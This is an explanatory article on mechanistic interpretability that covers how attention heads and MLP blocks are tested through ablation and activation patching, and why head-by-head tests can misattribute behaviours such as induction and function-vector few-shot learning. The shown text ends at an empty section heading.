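# Tracing language-model behaviours to attention heads, and what tests of one component at a time can miss

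## Attention heads, MLP blocks and the tests that link them to a behaviour

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's outputs by working out the computations inside it. Most of this research on language concerns the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer is a stack of layers. Each layer has a set of attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions in a text to the current one, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which transforms the information at each position separately. Researchers have attributed whole behaviours to small sets of heads, such as continuing a repeated pattern (induction heads) and finding a fact in a long document (retrieval heads).

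A localisation claim is a statement that particular components are responsible for a behaviour. A component can be anything a researcher can remove or replace, such as a head, an MLP block, a whole layer or a single neuron. The strength of the claim depends on which components the researchers tested and what they did to them. Several well-known studies tested only heads, often one at a time. Judging what such tests can miss requires some knowledge of what heads and MLP blocks each do.

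### Inside a layer

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred to tens of thousands of numbers. Every position in the text keeps one such vector from the bottom of the stack to the top. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. Layers read from it and add to it. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) gives the update for position $t$ at layer $\ell$ in one line:

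$$r_t^{(\ell+1)} = r_t^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}_t^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}_t^{(\ell)}$$

The heads add their outputs to the stream first, and the MLP block then takes the updated stream as input. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a final matrix to get a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The model assigns a higher next-token probability to tokens with higher logits.

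The final vector is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of every head and MLP block. Apart from a rescaling step called layer normalisation, the step from this vector to the logits is linear, so a researcher can split any logit into one share per component, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) does. For example, the right continuation of "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" is "Mary". The logit difference is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", and it is also a sum of shares. For that reason, Heimersheim and Nanda trust this measure more than any other in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024). A component with a share of 1 raises the difference by 1 whatever the other components add, whereas raising a logit by 2 can raise the token's probability by one percentage point or by 40, depending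 on the starting probability.

An attention head has two jobs. One is to set how much weight each earlier position gets, and the other is to determine what the head copies from there. From the stream vector $x_i$ at the current position the head computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, and from every position $j$ up to and including the current one a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ and a value $v_j = W_V x_j$. Then

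$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l \le i}\exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad \mathrm{head}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ are positive and sum to one, and a position whose key lines up well with the query gets a large share. In the example, a head working at the last word might put most of its weight on "Mary", and its value and output matrices might turn the vector found there into a higher logit for "Mary". Elhage and colleagues stress that the two jobs are separable. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ fix the weights, $W_V$ and $W_O$ fix what the head copies, and a researcher can hold the one pair's result constant while changing the other's. The heads of a layer run in parallel and their outputs simply add up.

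The MLP block works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a non-linear function (a common one sets negative numbers to zero), and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the width of the stream: $\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\mathrm{out}}\, g(W_{\mathrm{in}}\, x)$. The numbers in the middle are the neurons, and a block typically has four times as many of them as the stream has dimensions. Because $g$ is non-linear, a neuron can respond when two pieces of information arrive together but stay at zero when only one does.

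### Why researchers started with the heads

Only attention moves information between positions. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has no layers. It predicts the next token from the current token alone, so it can at best learn which tokens tend to follow which. Any behaviour that depends on earlier tokens must therefore involve at least one attention head. This routing argument makes heads a natural place to look when tracing such behaviours.

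Models also have far fewer heads than MLP neurons. The translation model that Voita, Talbot and colleagues studied in 2019 had 48 heads in its encoder, the half of the network that reads the source sentence, and 12,288 neurons in the encoder's MLP blocks (six layers of 2,048). A language model with several billion parameters has on the order of a thousand heads, and a researcher can test them all in an afternoon. Heads are easier to inspect too, because a head's attention weights on a given sentence form a grid with words along both sides, while a neuron has only one number per position.

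Another reason was that Elhage and colleagues had found MLP blocks "much harder to get traction on". This was partly why they built their framework on models without MLP blocks, and they called this omission a major weakness of their work. MLP blocks hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Because many heads interact with these blocks, Elhage and colleagues estimated that less than the remaining third of a model can be understood through heads alone.

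### The head studies of 2019

The earliest large studies of heads examined machine-translation models and BERT, a Google model that fills in masked words and whose heads attend both forwards and backwards. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) treated each of BERT's 144 heads as a classifier. For a given word, they took the other word that received the most attention as the head's answer, then compared these answers with the grammatical links that annotators had marked in newspaper text. One head linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, compared with 40.0% for the best fixed rule, which was to always pick the word two places to the left. Another linked determiners such as "the" to their nouns with 94.3% accuracy, compared with 51.7% for a fixed rule. A third, given a later mention of something, picked a correct earlier mention 65% of the time,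 close to the 69% of a hand-written rule system.

These striking numbers are the best results. For compound nouns, the best head beat the fixed rule by only 0.2 points. No single head did well on syntax overall. The top score was 34.5%, against 26.3% for always choosing the word to the right. When Clark and colleagues trained a classifier on the attention of all the heads, plus some information about the words, it reached 77%, so the syntactic information in the attention maps was spread over many heads.

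Clark and colleagues also found that in layers 6 to 10, more than half of BERT's attention went to the marker that separates one text from the next. The direct-object head also attended to this marker, mostly from words that were not nouns. Clark and colleagues estimated how much BERT's output would change if the attention to the marker changed, and found almost no effect from layer 5 onwards. They concluded that a head probably attends to the marker when it has nothing to do. A heavy weight on an attention map can therefore have almost no effect on the output. Clark and colleagues removed no heads, so they could not say whether BERT used its direct-object head for anything. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) describe other experiments from the same year as Clark and colleagues' paper, in which researchers changed attention patterns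 drastically and got the same predictions. They say the shift from looking at heads to removing them began then.

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed attention heads from trained translation models by setting their outputs to zero, without retraining. They measured the effect in BLEU, which scores how closely a translation matches human ones from 0 to 100. The full English-to-French model scored 36.05. Only eight of the 96 self-attention heads in its encoder changed the score significantly when removed individually, and removing four of those eight raised it. Most layers could also be reduced to a single head with little loss, but some needed several. The largest drop came in the last of the layers that link the output sentence to the source sentence, where keeping only one head lowered the score by 13.56 points. The same change in the previous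 layer of that kind lowered it by 1.55.

Heads that can be removed one at a time with little effect may still matter together. Michel and colleagues found that 88 of the 96 encoder self-attention heads in a translation model looked dispensable individually, but removing encoder heads together until a fifth remained lowered BLEU by about six points, to around 30. They could remove 20% of heads across the whole translation model, and 40% across BERT, before performance visibly suffered, and beyond that it dropped sharply. Kadem and Zheng cite Michel and colleagues' paper for a removable share of 70–90% in BERT, but the paper's main result is 40%. Michel and colleagues described most heads as redundant given the rest of the model, meaning that several components can each supply the same contribution, so losing one of them changes little.

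In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) pruned the encoder from 48 heads to 10 with a loss of 0.15 BLEU on one English-to-Russian dataset, and to 4 with a loss of 0.25 on another made of film subtitles. They first sorted the important heads by what each attended to: a neighbouring word, a word in a particular grammatical relation, or the rarest word in the sentence. Then they gave every head a gate, added a penalty for each open gate, and continued training. The heads with a recognisable role were pruned last.

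The two results are often cited together, and *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) presents both as evidence of redundancy, but they came from different interventions. Voita and colleagues froze the decoder, the half that writes the translation, and kept training the rest of the encoder, including its MLP blocks, as heads were removed. With few heads left, those that had tracked neighbouring words also took over tracking grammatical relations. Their experiment therefore shows that a translation model can get by on a handful of encoder heads once it has had time to adjust, but not that the original model relied on that handful. Both papers also measured performance on a whole task, which is weak evidence of which heads produce any one behaviour.

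Later theory makes it less surprising that models have both specialised heads and spare ones. In the simplified mathematical model of *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), with $H$ heads and $F$ hidden features in the data, about $H - F$ heads can be removed without much loss, leaving roughly one per feature. Real networks look less tidy, and *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* points to newer experiments with learned gates in which a head's effect depended on the context and on which other heads were active.

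### What the routing argument leaves open

When a model answers a question about a name it read earlier in a text, attention must have carried information from the name's position to the position where the model answers, because MLP blocks work within a single position. Switching off every attention head would therefore destroy the behaviour in any transformer. This would not show that a few specific heads are enough to produce the behaviour, or that the MLP blocks contribute nothing to it.

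We know from the architecture alone that some attention is necessary, but this doesn't favour any particular short list of heads. It doesn't limit how many heads are involved, and different heads could move the information on different inputs. The information may also travel in stages. Elhage and colleagues describe pairs in which one head copies information to an intermediate position and a second head copies it on from there. They note that the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of layers, while the number of heads grows only in proportion to the number of layers.

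An MLP block can contribute to a behaviour without moving information between positions. At the position a head copies from, it can turn the raw tokens into the information that the head copies. It can also write the features that make a query match a key, and after the copying it can turn the copied information into a prediction. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this last role with an invented circuit (a circuit is a set of components and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism of a behaviour). In their example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two together by raising the logit of "Prize". Removing the head removes the behaviour, so a study that tested only heads would correctly find it necessary. The study might then call it the "Nobel Prize head",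 even though the head contributes no knowledge of the prize.

*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) studies networks that have no MLP blocks. In these networks the final vector is, by construction, the sum of the token vectors and the outputs of the heads, so the mechanism could only be in the heads. The result cannot be assumed to hold in a model with MLP blocks without testing those blocks.

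### Removing a component, and putting it back

The basic test is ablation, which replaces a component's output with something uninformative to see what the model loses. Zero ablation puts in zeros, as Michel and colleagues did. Mean ablation puts in the component's average output over a dataset, and resample ablation puts in its output on some other input. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) finds all three in use across well-known projects, and repeats the objection that zeros and averages both push a network into states it would never reach by itself. If performance then collapses, the component may have been important, or the later layers may just have received input unlike anything in training. Zero ablation has a further problem when a head writes nearly the same vector on every input. Later layers have learned to expect that constant, and zeroing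 the head removes it along with any information the head carried.

In resample ablation, the choice of the other input determines what the test measures. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". If the replacement activations come from "The Louvre is in", only the identity of the landmark changes, since both prompts are in English, name a landmark and ask for a place. This makes the test precise, but it also misses components that handle what the prompts share. For example, if two prompts about who leads which country differ only in naming Angela Merkel or Joe Biden, the test will miss any component that registers "the answer is a country", because that component does the same on both. A score near zero means that a component doesn't respond to the particular difference between the prompts, but it may still be essential to the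 answer.

Copying activations from one run into another is called activation patching, and it goes in two directions. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the restoring direction as three runs. The first is on the clean prompt, and the researcher saves the activations. The second is on the corrupted prompt. The third is on the corrupted prompt again, with one component's activation set to its saved clean value. The score is the share of the lost logit difference that comes back:

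$$\text{effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris" is 4 on the clean prompt, −2 on the corrupted one and 1 after the patch. The effect is then 3/6, or one half. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a patch can raise this score just by damaging the output. If the patch made the two logits equal, for example, the difference would be 0 and the score 2/6, even though nothing had been restored, so it is worth checking the two logits separately.

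Patching activations from a clean run into a corrupted one, called denoising, tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Patching from a corrupted run into a clean one, called noising or resample ablation, tests whether the component is necessary to maintain it. Neither result implies the other. In the Nobel circuit, noising identifies both the head and the neuron, but denoising identifies only the neuron, because restoring the head's clean output doesn't restore the behaviour while the word it must combine with is still wrong.

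Restoring the neuron is sufficient to bring "Prize" back because the neuron's saved value already contains the work of the head below it. In general, a patched component carries whatever the earlier layers computed for it on the clean prompt, so restoring it doesn't show that it is enough by itself. A stricter test keeps the proposed circuit on its clean values, corrupts every other component, and checks whether the behaviour survives. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend this test for confirming a circuit, with a wide range of prompts. It is much harder to pass, but passing it supports the claim that the named components are enough.

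Removing a component can also affect the output by more than one route. The direct effect is the loss of the component's own addition to the final sum. Removal also changes the stream that every later head and MLP block reads, so their outputs may change too. The total effect includes both routes, and ordinary ablation measures the total. Suppose a head adds 2 logits to the right answer, and a later MLP block reads that and adds 1 more. The direct effect is 2 and the total is 3. If instead a later head adds an extra 1.5 logits when the first head is removed, the direct effect is still 2, but ablation shows a loss of only 0.5. Researchers call this compensation self-repair. They separate the routes with path patching, in which the replaced activation reaches only one chosen later component, or only the output, while everything else receives the original.

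Zhang and Nanda measured how much a head-by-head search misses. They started with a circuit of attention heads that earlier researchers had found in GPT-2 Small for the John-and-Mary task. They then patched every head in the model one at a time, and counted a head as found if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. Every head they describe as found belonged to the published circuit. But when they measured logit difference, the search found only one of the three main heads that copy the right name to the output. When they corrupted the prompt with random noise instead of swapping a name, and measured probability, it found none of the three. The earlier researchers had needed path patching and a lot of manual inspection to find the full set.

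### Two heads and three logits

A hypothetical example shows how a search of this kind can go wrong. Two heads, A and B, together supply 3 logits of a model's preference for the right answer, and ablating both removes all 3. The heads could supply these logits in several ways. Their contributions might add, with 2 logits from A and 1 from B. Either head alone might be enough to supply all 3. Or the 3 logits might appear only when both heads are intact.

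| How the heads combine | Loss: ablate A | Loss: ablate B | Loss: ablate both | Gain: restore A only | Gain: restore B only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They add (2 and 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both must work | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns start with both heads ablated. When the heads' effects add, every test gives the same result. When either head is enough, ablating one at a time causes no loss, so a researcher may rule out both, yet restoring either one brings back the whole effect. When both heads must work, ablating one at a time makes each look responsible for all 3 logits, and restoring either one alone does nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda describe these last two cases as an OR gate and an AND gate.

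The reversal occurs because restoring A when both heads are ablated leaves only B missing, so the gain is 3 minus the effect of ablating B. With two heads, the restoring columns therefore add no information to the ablation columns, but with 144 heads they do, because restoring one head when all are ablated leaves the other 143 ablated, which is a very different experiment from ablating one.

The first row of the table is the normal case for direct effects, because contributions to the residual stream add. The other two rows arise when a later component depends on the outputs of both heads. That component may be a neuron that responds only to the combination, or a backup head that becomes active when the first head's output is removed. Heimersheim and Nanda associate the AND pattern with heads in series, where a later head depends on an earlier one, and the OR pattern with parallel heads that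 can substitute for each other. Both patterns occur in real transformers, usually in partial form, so a loss of 0.4 may come from a minor head or from a major one with a good backup.

One check that takes little compute is to add up the losses from ablating each head alone and compare the total with the loss from ablating the same heads together. In the three rows here, the single losses sum to 3, 0 and 6, while the joint loss is 3 each time. However, the check needs a candidate set of heads, and a sweep (the same test on every component of a given kind) will not reveal one if each member scores zero alone. BERT's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Michel and colleagues could not try the combinations, so they ranked their heads by an importance score and removed them in that order.

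B in the example could be an MLP block instead of a head, and the researcher might ablate only heads, one at a time. If the effects of A and B add, the researcher correctly attributes 2 logits to A but misses the third, which comes from B. If either component is enough on its own, ablating A changes nothing and the researcher finds no effect. If both are needed, ablating A removes the whole 3-logit effect, but the results don't show that ablating the MLP block would have done the same.

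## Induction heads and function-vector heads in few-shot learning

In few-shot learning, a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", a capable model continues with "late", although the prompt never names the task and the model's weights stay the same. Few-shot learning is one form of in-context learning, the broader ability to use earlier text to predict later text.

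Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that attention heads called induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in large models. Other researchers commonly took this to include few-shot learning. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested that interpretation on 12 models and found that few-shot learning depended mainly on other heads, whose scores correlate with those of induction heads.

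### How two heads continue a pattern

In a text of the form A B … A, where A and B are any two tokens, an induction circuit raises the logit for B at the second A, so the model predicts that B will follow A again. The circuit requires two heads in different layers.

The earlier head is a previous-token head. In the sequence A B … A, it attends from B to the first A and adds information about A to the residual stream at B. The induction head is in a later layer and acts at the second A, where its query encodes the current token, A. Its keys are computed from the part of the residual stream where the previous-token head wrote, so the key at B also encodes A. Because this key matches the query, the induction head puts most of its attention on B. Its value and output matrices then copy the token from that position, which raises the logit for B.

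To predict that B will follow A again, an induction head needs a head in an earlier layer that copies information about A to B's position. A head computes its attention from the vectors at two positions, and without the earlier head, the vector at B's position has no information about A. Ordinary one-layer models therefore have no induction heads. The circuit also works on pairs of tokens that never appeared together in training, because it matches and copies whatever tokens the context contains.

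To find induction heads, researchers give a model $N$ random tokens followed by the same $N$ tokens again. Random tokens rule out familiar phrases that the model could complete from memory. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, write the induction score of a head as

$$I = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1} a_{N+k,\;k+1}$$

where $a_{i,j}$ is the head's attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$. With $N = 5$ the sequence is A B C D E A B C D E. The first term of the sum is the weight from position 6, the second A, to position 2, the first B. A head that always puts all its attention on the token that came next last time scores 1.

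This score covers only half of Olsson and colleagues' definition, which requires an induction head to attend to the right token and also to raise that token's logit. In their models with more than 16 layers, they found a few heads that attend to the right token but mostly raise the logits of other tokens. A study that ranks heads by attention alone, as most later studies do, would count those as induction heads.

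### The case for induction heads

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts late tokens than early ones. Their in-context learning score is the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th, averaged over many texts, where the loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. They preferred this score to accuracy on few-shot tasks because it doesn't depend on a choice of tasks, but they acknowledged that it doesn't isolate any specific behaviour.

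"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" studied 34 models in four groups: small attention-only models, small models with MLP blocks, larger models with MLP blocks and up to 13 billion parameters, and small models with a modified architecture. The paper gave six arguments and rated each one separately for each type of model. The table shows the ratings for the stronger claim, that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning.

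| Argument | Small, heads only | Small, with MLP blocks | Large, with MLP blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Induction heads and in-context learning appear together in training | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| 2. A change of architecture shifts both together | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| 3. Ablating induction heads reduces in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Not run |
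| 4. Induction heads in large models also do more abstract tasks | – | – | Plausibility |
| 5. The weights show how induction heads work | Weak, mechanistic | – | – |
| 6. Small and large models develop alike | – | – | Analogy |

The first argument rests on an abrupt change early in training. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, and induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models showed neither change. Predictions on the opening of a Harry Potter novel also changed as induction would suggest. After the change, a model was better at completing "Dursleys", which had appeared before, and worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs". But other mechanisms could have formed at the same time. Olsson and colleagues suggest that models may be learning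 to combine heads across layers in general, which would make induction heads and many other mechanisms possible. They also had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each large model, compared with 200 of each small one, so the shared timing is weaker evidence for the large models.

For the second argument they changed the architecture so that each head could blend the key at a position with the key at the position before:

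$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a number that the head learns in training, and $\sigma$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. The blend puts information about A into B's key without a previous-token head, so even a one-layer model can form an induction head. One-layer models with this change showed the jump in in-context learning, and two-layer models showed it earlier than before. This is good evidence that induction is enough to produce the jump in small models, but larger models may also use other mechanisms.

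The remaining arguments for large models are weaker, in line with their ratings. In the 13-billion-parameter model, some heads that copied random sequences also helped with translation or matched lines of the same category. Olsson and colleagues chose these heads as examples, so the examples don't show how much such heads contribute to in-context learning overall. The sixth argument is that the training curves look the same at every size. The rival explanation that Olsson and colleagues found most compelling is that larger models have room for many more combinations of heads, which could form in the same period of training and together matter more than induction.

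In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, described a different kind of test. In two-layer models without MLP blocks, he replaced a head's attention pattern with an idealised one and measured how much of the head's contribution remained. For the previous-token head, always attending one position back kept 99% of the contribution. For the induction head, a simple matching rule kept about 65%, and allowing matches on two preceding tokens raised that to about 75%. So even in a tiny model, about a quarter of the induction head's contribution came from attention that the standard description doesn't cover.

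### What the ablations could measure

Only the third argument relies on removing heads from trained models. Olsson and colleagues zeroed one head at a time in models of up to six layers and repeated this throughout training, for a total of more than 50,000 ablations. In the small models without MLP blocks, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. They ran no ablations on the larger models because of the compute required. They estimate that the compute for a full set of ablations grows with the number of parameters to the power 1.33, so a model ten times as large needs about 21 times as much.

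In their main ablations, they held every attention pattern at its value from the intact model. This isolates what a head contributes through the information it copies, but it understates the importance of previous-token heads. A previous-token head supports induction by changing the keys of a later head, and when patterns are frozen, the later head still attends to the right place. A previous-token head could therefore score close to zero in this test even if induction would fail without it.

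MLP blocks were a larger problem. In a model without them, in-context learning can only come from the heads, and the heads' contributions are nearly additive when attention patterns are frozen. In a model with MLP blocks, it can also come from blocks and heads working together. Olsson and colleagues describe two ways ablating heads could then mislead. Removing a head that plays no real part might shift the input to an MLP block enough to disrupt its neurons, which would make the head look important. Alternatively, a block might normally use two heads but work well with either, so removing either one alone would make it look unimportant. They concluded that induction heads are the main mechanism in small models without MLP blocks, and called the evidence for models with MLP blocks only suggestive. They ablated heads but not MLP blocks, so they did not measure what the blocks contributed.

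Oddly, ablating most of the other heads increased Olsson and colleagues' in-context learning score. Suppose a model has a loss of 4.0 on the 50th token and 3.6 on the 500th, a gap of 0.4. A researcher removes a head that helps with ordinary prediction, such as predicting which words tend to follow which. The loss on the 50th token rises to 4.3, but the loss on the 500th rises only to 3.8, because the model can recover some of the lost predictions from the longer context. The model is now worse at both positions, but the gap has grown to 0.5. Olsson and colleagues attribute the increase to this kind of overlap, where a token that the model could have predicted either with the ablated head or from context now counts towards in-context learning.

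The gap is also nearly the same, about 0.4, for a two-layer model and for one with 13 billion parameters. The larger model predicts better throughout the text, but most of its advantage arises within the first ten tokens, before the part of the text that the score covers. Few-shot accuracy, by contrast, improves greatly with size. This difference alone is a reason to doubt that the score measures what people usually mean by in-context learning in large models.

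Some heads also did not behave as expected for their type. In the six-layer model with MLP blocks, ablating one induction head changed the score in the opposite direction from ablating the others. In the six-layer model without MLP blocks, ablating a head that was not an induction head had much the same effect as undoing the abrupt change in training. Olsson and colleagues list both results as unexplained.

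### Other heads can make up for a deleted one

Removing induction heads one at a time can hide their importance, even when a model relies on them entirely to solve a task. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained a two-layer model without MLP blocks to label handwritten characters. Each prompt showed two characters, each followed by its label, then repeated one of them for the model to label. The labels changed at random from prompt to prompt, so the model could solve the task only by learning them in context. It reached 99.99% accuracy, and all eight heads in its second layer showed some induction behaviour.

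Singh and colleagues then ablated each of these heads individually. Seven of the eight ablations had almost no effect, and accuracy was still around 98% without Head 3, the strongest head. They also ran the reverse test, switching off all the second-layer heads except one. Head 3 reached about 98% by itself, and several others did well too, roughly in order of their induction strength. A researcher who ran only the first test might conclude that no single head mattered much, because the remaining heads could make up for the loss of any one of them, even Head 3.

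Singh and colleagues describe the heads as additive, but additive heads can still look interchangeable, like those in the earlier two-head example, because accuracy has a ceiling. If Head 3 gives the right label a lead of 4 logits and the other heads together add another 4, deleting either Head 3 or the others leaves a lead of 4, and almost every answer is still right. A measure without a ceiling, such as the logit difference, would show the drop from 8 to 4.

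The model could also learn the task without the spare heads. When Singh and colleagues trained it from scratch with only one second-layer head active, it reached near-perfect accuracy whichever head they chose, though more slowly. In the first layer they found three previous-token heads, each of which could support at least one of the strongest induction heads above chance. They warn that studies relying only on deletion may wrongly dismiss components that perform a function. The result shows that this can happen, but their model was tiny and its task artificial, so we can't infer how often it happens in large language models.

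### Function vectors

Literal induction is a poor fit for many few-shot tasks. In "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", the answer "late" appears nowhere in the prompt, so the model cannot copy it. In 2023, Todd and colleagues, and separately Hendel and colleagues, proposed another mechanism after finding that a model forms a compact internal representation of the task. Researchers can extract this representation as a single vector, called a function vector. Adding it to the model's computation makes the model carry out the task even when the prompt has no useful examples.

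Todd and colleagues' method for finding the responsible heads, as Yin and Steinhardt describe and use it, is a form of activation patching. For each task $t$, the researcher runs the model on many correct few-shot prompts and averages the output of head $a$ to get $\bar a^{t}$. Then the researcher shuffles the answers among the examples, so that "hot" might go with "short" and "tall" with "cold". The shuffled prompt $\tilde p$ keeps the format and the words but loses the rule. The function-vector score is the increase in the model's output for the correct answer $y$ when the averaged value replaces the head's own output:

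$$S_{FV}(a \mid \tilde p) = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a^{t})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

Averaging a head's output over prompts for the same task removes the details of any one prompt and keeps what the prompts have in common. If the model gives "late" a probability of 5% on the shuffled prompt and 12% after the replacement, the head scores 0.07. Yin and Steinhardt averaged this score over 37 tasks, including antonyms, translation and capital cities, with ten examples in each prompt.

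To check that the vectors work, they added up the average outputs of the top 2% of heads by function-vector score and inserted the sum a third of the way up the model while it read shuffled prompts. In most of the models, this recovered most of the accuracy that the model had on correct prompts. Pythia 2.8B, one of a family of open research models, was an exception. The result suggests that these heads are sufficient to convey which task to do, but it doesn't show that they are sufficient to do it, because every other head and MLP block was still running. If the task was to name a country's capital, for example, those other components could have supplied the name.

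### The comparison on 12 models

Yin and Steinhardt scored every head for both mechanisms in seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B, which range from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They defined induction heads and function-vector heads as the top 2% of heads by the corresponding score. In seven of the 12 models the two sets had no heads in common, and in the others the overlap was 5–15%. In four of the models, the top 2% is only one to three heads, so a lack of overlap there is weak evidence that the two sets are distinct. Function-vector heads tended to be in slightly deeper layers than induction heads.

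The induction heads and function-vector heads were separate sets, but the induction and function-vector scores were correlated. In most models, the function-vector heads had induction scores at about the 90th to 95th percentile, and the induction heads had function-vector scores at about the same percentiles. Removing the top 10% of heads by induction score would therefore also remove many function-vector heads.

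Yin and Steinhardt replaced the outputs of 1% to 20% of heads with their averages and measured the models' few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks. For comparison, they ablated the same number of random heads. They first ablated the heads of each type with the highest scores. Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy the most, especially in larger models, but removing induction heads also reduced it more than removing random heads. The induction-head result agrees with earlier ablation studies, including one by Crosbie and Shutova in 2024, that supported a role for induction heads in few-shot learning.

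To exclude the overlap, they then spared any head in the top 2% for function vectors when removing induction heads, and any head in the top 2% for induction when removing function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still caused a large loss. The difference grew with model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, both kinds mattered about equally. The results were similar when they replaced head outputs with zeros or with the output of another head.

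The result reversed on the measure Olsson and colleagues had used, which Yin and Steinhardt call the token-loss difference to distinguish it from few-shot learning. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads changed this measure more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap was smaller in larger models. Yin and Steinhardt think the choice of measure is the main reason their findings conflict with earlier work. Olsson and colleagues had distinguished the two meanings of in-context learning and said which one they were measuring, so the new results are mainly evidence against the way others extended their claim.

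The function-vector score already measures a causal effect on few-shot answers, while the induction score only records attention on random tokens, so function-vector heads start with an advantage in any test on few-shot tasks. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this advantage by scoring heads on 26 tasks and testing on 19 others, eight of them new, but the prompt format was the same. The function-vector heads left after excluding the top 2% for induction may still score higher on induction than 90% of all heads, so the test can't show that induction-like attention is irrelevant to what they do. Finally, the ablations covered only heads, so they don't show how much of few-shot learning takes place in the MLP blocks.

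### How one set of heads can get credit for another's effect

Ablating random heads as a control would not have revealed the problem with the earlier ablations. A hypothetical model might have 1,000 heads, of which 20 are function-vector heads. Removing any one of the 20 lowers few-shot accuracy by 2 points, these losses are additive, and removing any other head has no effect. Because induction and function-vector scores are correlated, 10 of the 20 are among the top 100 heads for induction.

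| Heads ablated | Function-vector heads among them | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Top 100 by induction score | 10 | 20 points |
| 100 at random | 2 on average | 4 points |
| Top 100 by induction score, sparing function-vector heads | 0 | 0 points |

Induction contributes nothing in this model, but a researcher who ran only the first two tests would find that induction heads matter five times as much as random ones, even with a correct measurement and a control group of the right size. Comparing against random heads rules out that removing any 100 heads does the same damage, but not that the damage comes from a second property high-scoring heads share, since random heads mostly lack that property too.

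The third test requires knowing about function vectors, which nobody had a score for before 2023. Other mechanisms may correlate with both scores in the same way. If a set of heads still has an effect after the heads linked to one rival mechanism are excluded, it has been distinguished only from that rival. Yin and Steinhardt also ask whether further mechanisms might explain few-shot learning more completely.

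### Heads that change during training

The correlation may come from how heads develop during training. Yin and Steinhardt tracked the heads of the seven Pythia models across eight training checkpoints. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000, and their scores then rose gradually until the end of training. Many heads that ended with high function-vector scores had started with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. They found no head that changed from a high function-vector score to a high induction score.

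Yin and Steinhardt favour the conjecture that a head learns the simple induction mechanism early in training and later replaces it with one that works better for few-shot tasks. Their other conjecture is that the heads keep both mechanisms, and the induction score falls only because their attention has to serve several purposes. This second conjecture is hard to reconcile with the ablations, in which function-vector heads without top induction scores still mattered a great deal. The first doesn't explain why some function-vector heads never had high induction scores.

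Few-shot accuracy also began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared, well before function-vector heads did. A mechanism other than function-vector heads, perhaps induction, must therefore support the early improvement. As future work, Yin and Steinhardt suggest testing whether induction is a necessary stage by suppressing induction heads during training and checking whether function-vector heads still form.

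### More induction without better few-shot learning

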